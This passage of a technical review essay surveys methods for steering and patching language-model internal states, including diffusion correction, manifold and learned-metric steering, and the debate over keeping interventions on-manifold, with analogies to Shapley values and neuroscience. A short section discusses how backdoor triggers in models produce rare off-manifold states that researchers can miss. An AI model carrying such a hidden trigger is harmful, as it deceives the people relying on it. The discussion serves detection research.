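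Luo and colleagues measured the damage to unedited states by passing the states at nearly every position of a text through the correction and recording how much worse the language model then predicted the text. They compared this with replacing the states by sparse autoencoder reconstructions:

| Increase in prediction loss | Diffusion model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, base | 0.0513 | 0.1976 |
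| Llama-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.0860 | 0.2224 |

The diffusion model did less damage than the autoencoder even on the instruction-tuned model, whose states neither method was trained on. The comparison is uneven because the autoencoder can use only a few directions for each state, while the diffusion model has no such restriction and had 3.4 billion parameters to the autoencoder's 1 billion. Still, it shows that the diffusion model's repairs do fairly little damage on average, but an average over web text could hide a large change to the one variable an experiment depends on.

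The diffusion model also generated states from pure noise that resembled natural ones. Luo and colleagues measured the resemblance with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets. For Llama-8B, the distance from natural states was 5.93 for the generated states, 6.91 for autoencoder reconstructions and 2.60 for a second sample of natural states. They call the generated states "near-indistinguishable" from real ones, partly because the two sets overlap when plotted along the two directions of greatest variation. This claim is too strong, because Finlayson and colleagues found that later layers process random vectors differently from natural states even when the means and covariances match. A better test would run the generated states through those layers.

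Larger diffusion models gave better results. Luo and colleagues trained four, with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters, on states from a Llama model with about 1 billion. The training loss followed

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The part of the loss above 0.52 therefore halves with each 60-fold increase in computation. Steering towards positive sentiment improved along with the loss. The best corrector was about three times the size of the model whose states it corrected, though training it took less than six days on one graphics processor.

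Strong steering usually makes text incoherent. Luo and colleagues tested the correction when steering along 500 randomly chosen autoencoder directions, towards personality traits, and towards positive sentiment, and it reduced the incoherence in all three tests. They varied the steering strength and had a language model grade the text for fluency and for the intended property. At equal fluency, corrected steering generally produced more of the property. For sentiment, the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical state.

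At a given strength, the correction may improve fluency partly by undoing some of the edit. For an "evil" persona, a strength of 2.0 without correction gave the same fluency as a strength of 3.0 with it. This is a problem for experiments that measure the effect of a particular edit, but not for steering, where one can increase the strength until the text has enough of the property. A useful control would be to pass the unedited state through the same correction and subtract any change in the output.

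Luo and colleagues' diffusion model treats each token separately and receives no information about the prompt, so it can return a state that would be natural in some web text but does not fit the states at neighbouring tokens. Luo and colleagues suggest modelling several tokens together and giving the model the original state as a guide.

*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same family of techniques purely for control, learning a flow that moves states towards those of concise reasoning. On maths problems, the steered states were on average 5.4 times closer to the target distribution than those produced by a linear method. This measure compares whole distributions, so it doesn't show that each state was right for its own problem.

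### Moving along a fitted curve

When a concept, such as the days of the week, has a known order, researchers can map the natural states directly and steer along the map. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this for weekdays, months, letters and ages in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the state at the last token after layer 28 of 32.

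To fit the curve, they reduced the states to the 64 directions of greatest variation, averaged the states of all questions with the same answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. The curve was a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open one for letters and ages. They fitted a second curve to the square roots of the model's output probabilities, because the Euclidean distance between the square roots is proportional to the *Hellinger distance*, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

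A straight path between two days cuts across the loop, so its midpoint can be far from every day. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, the nearest days, and between 0.97 and 1.22 from the others. The midpoint of the arc from Monday to Thursday would be 0.45 from Tuesday and Wednesday.

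The output probability moved smoothly from each day to the next along the curve. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of the line, some unrelated tokens became more likely than any day.

They describe the choice of path as a choice of *metric*, a rule G(h) for how much a small step costs at each point h. The length of a path π is

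∫ √(π̇ᵀ G(π) π̇) dt

where π̇ is the path's velocity. The best path under a metric is the shortest one, called a *geodesic*. They define three metrics:

- *Flat*: G = I. Every step costs the same, so the shortest path is a straight line.
- *Density*: G(h) = I/(αρ(h) + β), where ρ is high where natural states are common. With α = 0.99 and β = 0.01, a step costs 1 where ρ = 1 and 10 where ρ = 0. Crossing the circle would then cost close to 20, while going halfway round it would cost 3.14.
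- *Pullback*: G(h) = JᵀgJ + εI, where J lists how fast each output changes with each entry of the state, and g measures distance between outputs. A step costs as much as it changes the output.

The pullback metric contains no information about which states are natural. In the three-unit network, if we ignore the tiny εI term, the length of a small step is the size of the change in 2·h₂ + h₃. Every path from (1, 0, 1) to (5, 0, 5) along which the output never falls therefore has length 4, including paths that activate the dormant unit. The density and pullback metrics therefore need not give the same shortest path, and whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

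Wurgaft and colleagues made three comparisons. They checked whether distances between states, measured along the curve or in a straight line, predict distances between outputs. They steered along each path and measured its *energy*, the accumulated distance of the outputs from the curve of natural outputs. They also worked backward from outputs to states, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for states that would produce it, without using the curve of natural states in the search. The R² in the last two columns measures how well a path matches the curve of natural states, with 1 for a perfect match.

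| Task | Distance correlation: curve / straight | Energy: curve / straight | R²: reverse search / straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

On average, the energy was 2.8 times lower along the curve. The reverse search is the most interesting result because it started from the outputs and still found states near the natural curve. However, it could move only along the 32 directions in which natural states vary most, which ruled out most dormant directions.

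The difference in energy comes partly from how much of the state each method changed, not only from the shape of the path. Steering along the curve changed 64 components of the state and left the rest unchanged. Steering in a straight line replaced the entire state with a weighted average of two class averages, which erased everything specific to the prompt. A fair comparison would change the same components in both cases.

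The method extends to surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model long random walks over a grid of 25 words, and the model learned from them which words were neighbours. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface moved the model's predictions across the grid but hardly changed their position on the other axis.

They also trained a video model of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight path produced blurred images. The distance correlation of 0.99 for this model is weaker evidence, because they computed the "output" probabilities from the distances between internal states rather than from the predicted images.

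The curve only partly explains how Llama answers calendar questions. Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation in the same model to around layer 18, where the model appears to add ordinary numbers. The answer is already present by layer 28, so moving along the curve changes the answer without testing how the model computed it. Wurgaft and colleagues list controlling intermediate variables as future work. They also suggest that position on a fitted curve could serve as the variable in a causal abstraction. This would limit the freedom that lets a flexible alignment map fit any algorithm, because every value of the variable would correspond to a state on a curve fitted to natural states.

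### Changing a model's estimate of a distribution

*The Shape of Beliefs* studies a case in which steering should change one property of the output and preserve another. Its prompts are lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, Llama-3.2-1B's predicted distribution for the next one has roughly the right mean and spread. The model's internal states for means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, form a curve.

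To raise the mean from 300 to 500, the usual method adds half the difference between the average states for 700 and 300. This moved the mean towards 500 but made the distribution much wider. Steering along the curve largely preserved the spread. Another method, which built its path from probes each trained to recognize a particular mean, preserved the spread only between 300 and 500.

In the same study, the model also predicted wide distributions without steering. When the numbers in a prompt suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, its predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 more numbers to recover. A wide distribution therefore does not by itself show that a state is unnatural. Straight steering still fails, because it changes the spread when the goal was to change only the mean. Whether the steered states are also unnatural depends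 on whether the chosen distribution of inputs includes such switches.

### Learning the geometry without labels

Fitting a curve requires a label for each prompt and a decision about whether the curve is open or closed. For traits such as flattery or persuasiveness, nobody knows the right shape. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, try to learn the metric instead. They train an encoder φ, a small network that gives each state a new set of coordinates, so that the distance between two states in these coordinates matches the Hellinger distance between their outputs. The learned metric is

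G(h) = J_φᵀJ_φ + εI

where J_φ lists how fast each coordinate changes with each entry of the state. An optimizer then looks for the shortest path between two average states. Training the encoder needs no answer labels and no order, but it does need a list of the relevant words, such as the seven weekdays.

Oozeer and colleagues compared this with the straight line and the fitted curve on Wurgaft and colleagues' four tasks, using an instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model:

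| Task | Energy: straight | Energy: fitted curve | Energy: learned metric | Final probability of target: straight and curve | Final probability of target: learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The learned metric put more probability on the target in every task. Its path had lower energy for weekdays and months but higher energy for letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the other methods look natural on the larger tasks partly because they barely move the output.

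The first two columns also bear on Wurgaft and colleagues' result. Here the straight line and the fitted curve changed only the same 64 components, and their energies were almost equal. Much of the earlier 2.8-fold advantage could therefore have come from how much of the state each method replaced. But neither path steered the model well in this experiment. For weekdays, the model's top choice was a weekday at only 4–5% of the points along the paths, so the comparison is weak evidence about which path passes through the days more naturally.

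The learned metric had the opposite advantage, because its path replaced the whole state of 4,096 numbers. When Oozeer and colleagues confined their encoders to 64 components, none steered better than the straight line. They did not test a straight line that replaces the whole state, leaving that for later work. The gains could therefore come from replacing more of the state rather than from the learned geometry.

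In their experiment on weekdays, Oozeer and colleagues report that paths under the learned metric and the exact pullback metric differed by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints, although they say elsewhere in the paper that they did not implement the exact metric. They take this match as evidence that the encoder has learned the right geometry. But two different metrics would also give nearly the same path if the optimizer had barely moved either path from a shared starting point, such as a straight line.

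## Whether interventions should stay on the manifold

Methods that keep modified states natural are worth the trouble only if natural states matter. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. The claim under test is about how the network works on real inputs.
2. In a state that no real input produces, the network may run computation that it never runs on real inputs.
3. An effect that depends on such computation is not evidence for the claim.

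An effect seen only in unnatural states supports the claim only as far as we have reason to think the usual computation produced it. The usual conclusion, that such an effect doesn't support the claim, is slightly too strong, because premise 2 is only that the network *may* run normally unused computation.

Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and a patch would succeed 90% of the time if it were. The patch might also succeed through a hidden pathway if the hypothesis were false. If that would happen only 10% of the time, a success raises the hypothesis's probability to 90%, but if it would happen 90% of the time, the probability stays at 50%. Searching for patches that change the output by any means makes the higher rate more likely. When Liu and Chen planted an easy pathway, most of DAS's successes on their gender task depended on it, although they found few signs of such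 pathways in standard interventions on unmodified models.

### Facts about what a network could do

Premise 1 does not hold for some legitimate claims. A pathway that real inputs never activate is still part of the network, and someone who wants to know what the weights can do has good reason to activate it. Testing whether a direction has no effect on later layers can also require states that real inputs don't produce.

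Backdoors seem to make it dangerous, as well as limiting, to require that interventions stay on the manifold. A rare trigger produces states far from those that ordinary inputs produce, so a researcher who stays close to the ordinary states will miss it. The best reply is that a trigger is itself an input, so the states it produces are natural for any distribution that includes it. A claim about safety should be about such a distribution.

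This reply helps researchers state the claim more than it helps them find a backdoor, because they don't know the trigger in advance. Leaving the manifold of ordinary text is a sensible way to find candidates, but confirming one requires an actual input. Mishra and colleagues proved that steered states almost never exactly match a state that a prompt produces, so steering a model into some behaviour doesn't show that a user could trigger it with a prompt.

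### Departures that change nothing relevant

Some departures from the manifold trigger no new computation, for example when a change lies in the null space of the next layer. Defenders of the requirement can accept this, since premise 2 is only a claim about what may happen, but they can ask for evidence that a particular departure is harmless. Such evidence is easy to provide for a single matrix but hard to provide for all the computation after the intervention site. Grant and colleagues conclude that any departure outside the null space of the layers is "potentially pernicious", and they cite patching experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

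"Potentially" is too broad to be a useful standard, because almost every partial patch changes something that later layers read, even when the patch works as intended. It makes more sense to ask for stronger evidence when the change is large or when an optimizer chose it, and to check whether the later computation stays within its usual bounds.

### Causes that always occur together

The most serious objection to banning unnatural states is that they are sometimes needed to separate correlated causes. In the three-unit network, whose natural states have the form (x, 0, x), the only way to find out which of the two equal units the output depends on is to give them different values, which makes the state unnatural.

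A strict ban on unnatural states would make interventions almost pointless. If the states at all positions of a layer are jointly natural after a patch, then some input produces exactly those states, and running the network on that input gives the same output. We could have learned the result without intervening. The "coherent counterfactual ablations" in *The Tangled Web They Weave* use this approach, changing the input and letting the unchanged network compute everything else. If the new input is realistic, every state is natural, but units that always change together still change together.

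Even patching the whole state at one position doesn't meet the literal standard. When we copy the state at "in" from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt, the copied vector is natural, but its combination with the Colosseum states at earlier positions isn't. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) make the same point about brains in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*. A perturbation that preserves the usual correlations within a chosen group of neurons necessarily breaks their correlations with neurons outside the group.

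One reply is to look for inputs that separate the causes. If a network's states for "long sentence" and "formal sentence" always occur together in a sample of legal texts, a few long, informal sentences would make the missing combination natural. When no input can separate the causes, Wu and colleagues hold that natural runs give no evidence for one causal description over the other. That view is consistent, but it leaves unanswered a question that engineers may need to answer, for example before removing one of the units.

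A better reply is to weaken the requirement so that the combination of values may be unnatural as long as the effect comes from computation that real inputs also use. This is the computational sense of "on-manifold". The state (1, 0, 5) meets this requirement, but (3, 2, 1) does not, because it works through the dormant unit. The weaker requirement therefore keeps the point of premise 3 and still allows the experiment.

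### A manifold that nobody can measure well

Estimating the manifold takes far more data than researchers usually have. For a state of 4,096 numbers, the covariance alone has about 8.4 million separate entries, and it describes only an ellipsoid. Covering a curved ten-dimensional surface with ten sample points along each dimension would take ten billion states. The surface also changes with the choice of inputs.

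The dependence on inputs is a smaller problem than the lack of data, because researchers can specify the input distribution they mean. A rough estimate of the natural states can still detect gross departures. But on Liu and Chen's tasks, patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often closer to the natural states than patches that succeeded through the right one, and it isn't obvious that more data would fix that. Recording the usual range of each later neuron takes much less data, though it misses unnatural combinations. The objection is therefore stronger against certifying a patch by its distance from the natural states than against requiring that the later computation be normal.

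### The same dispute over input features

Statisticians and machine learning researchers have had this argument about the inputs of a model. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide a prediction among the input features. To compute them, one adds the features in every possible order, records how much the expected prediction changes when each feature joins, and averages over the orders. The features that haven't yet joined need replacement values, and there are two main ways to draw them:

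- *Marginal* replacement draws them from their usual distribution, whatever the values of the known features.
- *Conditional* replacement draws them only from cases that match the known features.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two features. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the two are always equal, and the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½, so the difference to divide between the two features is ½.

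Suppose only x₂ = 1 is known. Under conditional replacement, x₁ must also be 1, so the expected prediction rises from ½ to 1. Adding x₂ after x₁ changes nothing, so x₂'s credit is the average of ½ and 0, which is ¼, although the model never uses x₂. Under marginal replacement, x₁ is still 0 or 1 at random, so the expected prediction stays at ½ and x₂ gets no credit.

This seems to settle the matter in favour of marginal replacement, until we change the model where there are no data. Let

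g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 4x₁(1 − x₂)

On the two inputs that occur, (0, 0) and (1, 1), g equals f. On (1, 0), which never occurs, g is 5. Marginal replacement uses that value:

| Model | Replacement | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| f | Marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| g | Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| g | Marginal | 1.5 | −1 |

The conditional values are the same for two models that behave identically on real data, and they assign credit to an unused feature. The marginal values differ between the two models, but even for an ordinary prediction, they depend partly on a response that no real input produces.

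Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement on causal grounds. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers fed into the program. Whatever the causal relations among the true features, the program's inputs cause its output, and setting one input leaves the others unchanged. The expectation under Pearl's do-operator is therefore exactly the marginal expectation. SHAP, a popular software package, had defined its values conditionally and used marginal replacement as an approximation, but they argue that marginal replacement is the correct definition. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) still describes the marginal version as a simplification that assumes independent features, and notes that it is widely used in practice.

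Their numerical tests add little to the causal argument. They used linear models and defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from its mean. This product is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so conditional replacement could not have scored better. A linear model also can't behave strangely off the data, as g does.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) takes the other side. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland object that marginal replacement evaluates the model at points the data never reach and can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated features. The last row of the table is an example. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application. We want the marginal answer when we are asking what a program does with an entry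 on a form, but we may want the conditional one when we are asking which measurements carry information about a disease.

Later work looked for a compromise. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) restricts the interventional calculation to the manifold, on the grounds that marginal replacement relies on inputs on which the model was never trained. With perfectly correlated features, this gives the conditional answer again, because (1, 1) is the only permitted input with x₂ = 1. The restriction can therefore help only when the features are not perfectly correlated in natural data. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for causal relations among the features. If a hidden common cause explains their correlation, the causal values equal the marginal ones, as Janzing and colleagues would expect. If one feature causes the other, the causal and marginal values differ, because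 changing the first feature also changes the second.

Resample ablation replaces part of a network's state marginally, without matching the new value to the rest of the state. Conditional replacement would draw a component's value only from runs that match the rest of the state. The other neurons in a layer usually determine that value almost exactly, so the draw would mostly restore the original value, and nearly every component would look unimportant. In the three-unit network, conditional replacement of h₃ never changes anything. Researchers who want to know what a component does therefore have to accept some unnatural combinations of values, and with them the risk of the spoofing Li and Janson describe.

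### What monkeys can learn to produce

Neuroscientists use the term "intrinsic manifold" for the patterns of activity that a group of neurons normally produces. In the best-known experiment on it, *Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014), two macaques moved a cursor to one of eight targets through a brain–computer interface that recorded 85 to 91 neural units in the motor cortex. The interface first reduced the units' activity to ten patterns in which they tended to vary together, then turned those patterns into a cursor velocity.

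Once a monkey controlled the cursor well, Sadtler and colleagues changed the translation in one of two ways. A *within-manifold* change altered how the ten patterns moved the cursor, so the monkey could succeed by using familiar patterns differently. An *outside-manifold* change altered how the units contributed to the patterns, so success required new combinations of activity. The monkeys largely regained control within hours in the 42 within-manifold sessions, but mostly didn't in the 54 outside-manifold sessions. The two kinds of change were equally disruptive at first and required similar adjustments from individual units, so neither factor explains the difference.

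Sadtler and colleagues changed the decoder and left the neurons alone, so they showed which patterns a brain can readily *produce*. They did not test what would happen if someone imposed other patterns on it, so their result isn't evidence that unnatural activity makes for bad experiments, although readers sometimes take it that way. The boundary also isn't permanent. According to Feulner and Clopath (2021), in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, monkeys can learn outside-manifold changes with progressive training over several days.

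The reason for the difference is unsettled. Wärnberg and Kumar (2019), in *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*, found that leaving the manifold required much larger changes to a simulated network's connections than staying within it. Feulner and Clopath's simulated network needed similar amounts of change in both cases, and it learned equally well within and outside the manifold if it received a correct error signal for every neuron. With noisy or incomplete error signals, it learned better within the manifold.

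The experiment suggests that a rough estimate of the manifold can still be useful. Sadtler and colleagues always used ten dimensions, although their best estimates for single days ranged from 4 to 16, and the resulting manifold still predicted what the monkeys could learn.

### Turning the cogwheel

Jazayeri and Afraz argue for imposing natural patterns. They imagine a Martian who studies a clock with a tool that can move any atom. The Martian would learn very little by moving atoms one by one, but would see how the clock works by turning a whole cogwheel, with its atoms fixed relative to each other. Neurons that normally vary together are like the atoms of a cogwheel, so an experimenter should change their activity together.

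If an off-manifold perturbation controls a behaviour selectively, they still count it as evidence that the neurons carry the relevant signal, and as a hint that the dimensions in which it was unnatural don't matter. For example, strong electrical stimulation of the visual cortex produces unnatural activity that people report as unfamiliar flashes of light, yet animals still turn their eyes towards the light's apparent location.

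An off-manifold perturbation with no effect is among the least informative results, because the neurons may be irrelevant or the perturbation may have failed to imitate how they work. In one study of mice, silencing the premotor cortex on one side left preparation for a movement intact, while silencing both sides disrupted it badly, because each side could compensate for the other. Backup heads in language models can mislead researchers in the same way.

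Unnatural perturbations can also obscure a simple principle. When researchers stimulated single cones in the human retina, people saw a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before. Jazayeri and Afraz find this valuable now, but suggest that if colour science had begun with such experiments, researchers could have missed that colour vision depends on three types of cone. They therefore recommend off-manifold perturbations mainly for systems whose natural activity researchers already understand.

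Neuroscientists can seldom keep their interventions on the manifold. Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, note that most electrical and optical stimulation falls outside it, because staying within it generally requires exciting and inhibiting individual neurons with millisecond precision. They add that stimulation outside the manifold may reveal dynamics in unexplored dimensions.

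### Respecting the order of events

An activity pattern can be natural but occur at the wrong time. Jazayeri and Afraz treat time as an extra dimension, with a separate manifold for each moment. Cooling a songbird's premotor nucleus slows the song but preserves its overall shape. By this standard, the intervention is off-manifold in time, although the activity at each instant is natural.

Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*, propose distinguishing *on-dynamics* from *off-dynamics* perturbations. The manifold is usually derived from correlations, which don't capture the direction in which activity moves. An on-dynamics perturbation would stay on the manifold and also follow the paths that activity typically takes. They start from an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who used light to make single neurons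 fire in living animals. It was much easier to tell from the surrounding network's activity which neuron had fired when the experimenters had triggered the spike than when it was spontaneous. Triggered and spontaneous spikes thus have different consequences, even though both consist of a single neuron firing.

The paper offers this distinction as a suggestion for future work and doesn't treat off-dynamics perturbations as mistakes. Spontaneous activity is sometimes off-dynamics by chance, and the paper points out that lesions, though very atypical, have taught neuroscientists a great deal about what brain areas do.

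Transformers have a partial equivalent. Every patch breaks the usual relation between a state and the layers before it, but this matters only if later computation can detect the break. It can do so after a patch at one position, but not after a patch to all positions of a layer. A state patched in at one position may therefore act differently if it never naturally follows the words before it.

### Where the comparison with brains fails

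The comparison between brains and artificial networks holds for the basic geometry. In both, units vary together, changing some of them breaks their correlations with the rest, and other parts may compensate. The differences are mostly in what the experimenter can do.

In an artificial network, a researcher can set a state exactly, record every unit, and repeat the same run with and without the change. The researcher can also trace an effect forward through the weights and check which units carried it. This makes the weaker, computational requirement practical for networks but not for brains.

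This control also makes a success with a learned direction weaker evidence than a success with an electrode, even if the two interventions are equally unnatural. Jazayeri and Afraz can treat an off-manifold success as good evidence partly because crude stimulation is unlikely to produce the right behaviour by accident. DAS makes thousands of small adjustments until it gets the right output, so it may find an accidental route to that output.

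People can also report that a colour is unlike any they have seen, whereas a language model always outputs a probability for each token in the same vocabulary. An unnatural state can therefore produce an output that looks ordinary.

### Which claims need natural states

Lamsiyah and colleagues assess evidence separately for each claim instead of giving a whole study one grade. The same approach suits the on-manifold requirement:

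| Claim | Must the modified state be natural? |
|---|---|
| The weights can produce this behaviour. | No. |
| Adding this vector controls the output. | No, but the output must stay good in the contexts where people will use it. |
| Later layers ignore this direction. | No. If natural states don't vary along it, the test has to leave them. |
| This part drives the output, and another that always varies with it doesn't. | No, it can't be. The effect must run through computation that real inputs also use. |
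| The network uses this variable in this way on real inputs. | Not necessarily, but the later computation must be the usual one. |
| This component supplies a certain share of the effect on real inputs. | As nearly as possible, because the replacement value can change the size of the effect. |
| The network doesn't use this component. | As nearly as possible, because a failed unnatural patch has too many explanations. |
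| Some prompt can trigger this behaviour. | Yes, and the proof is the prompt. |
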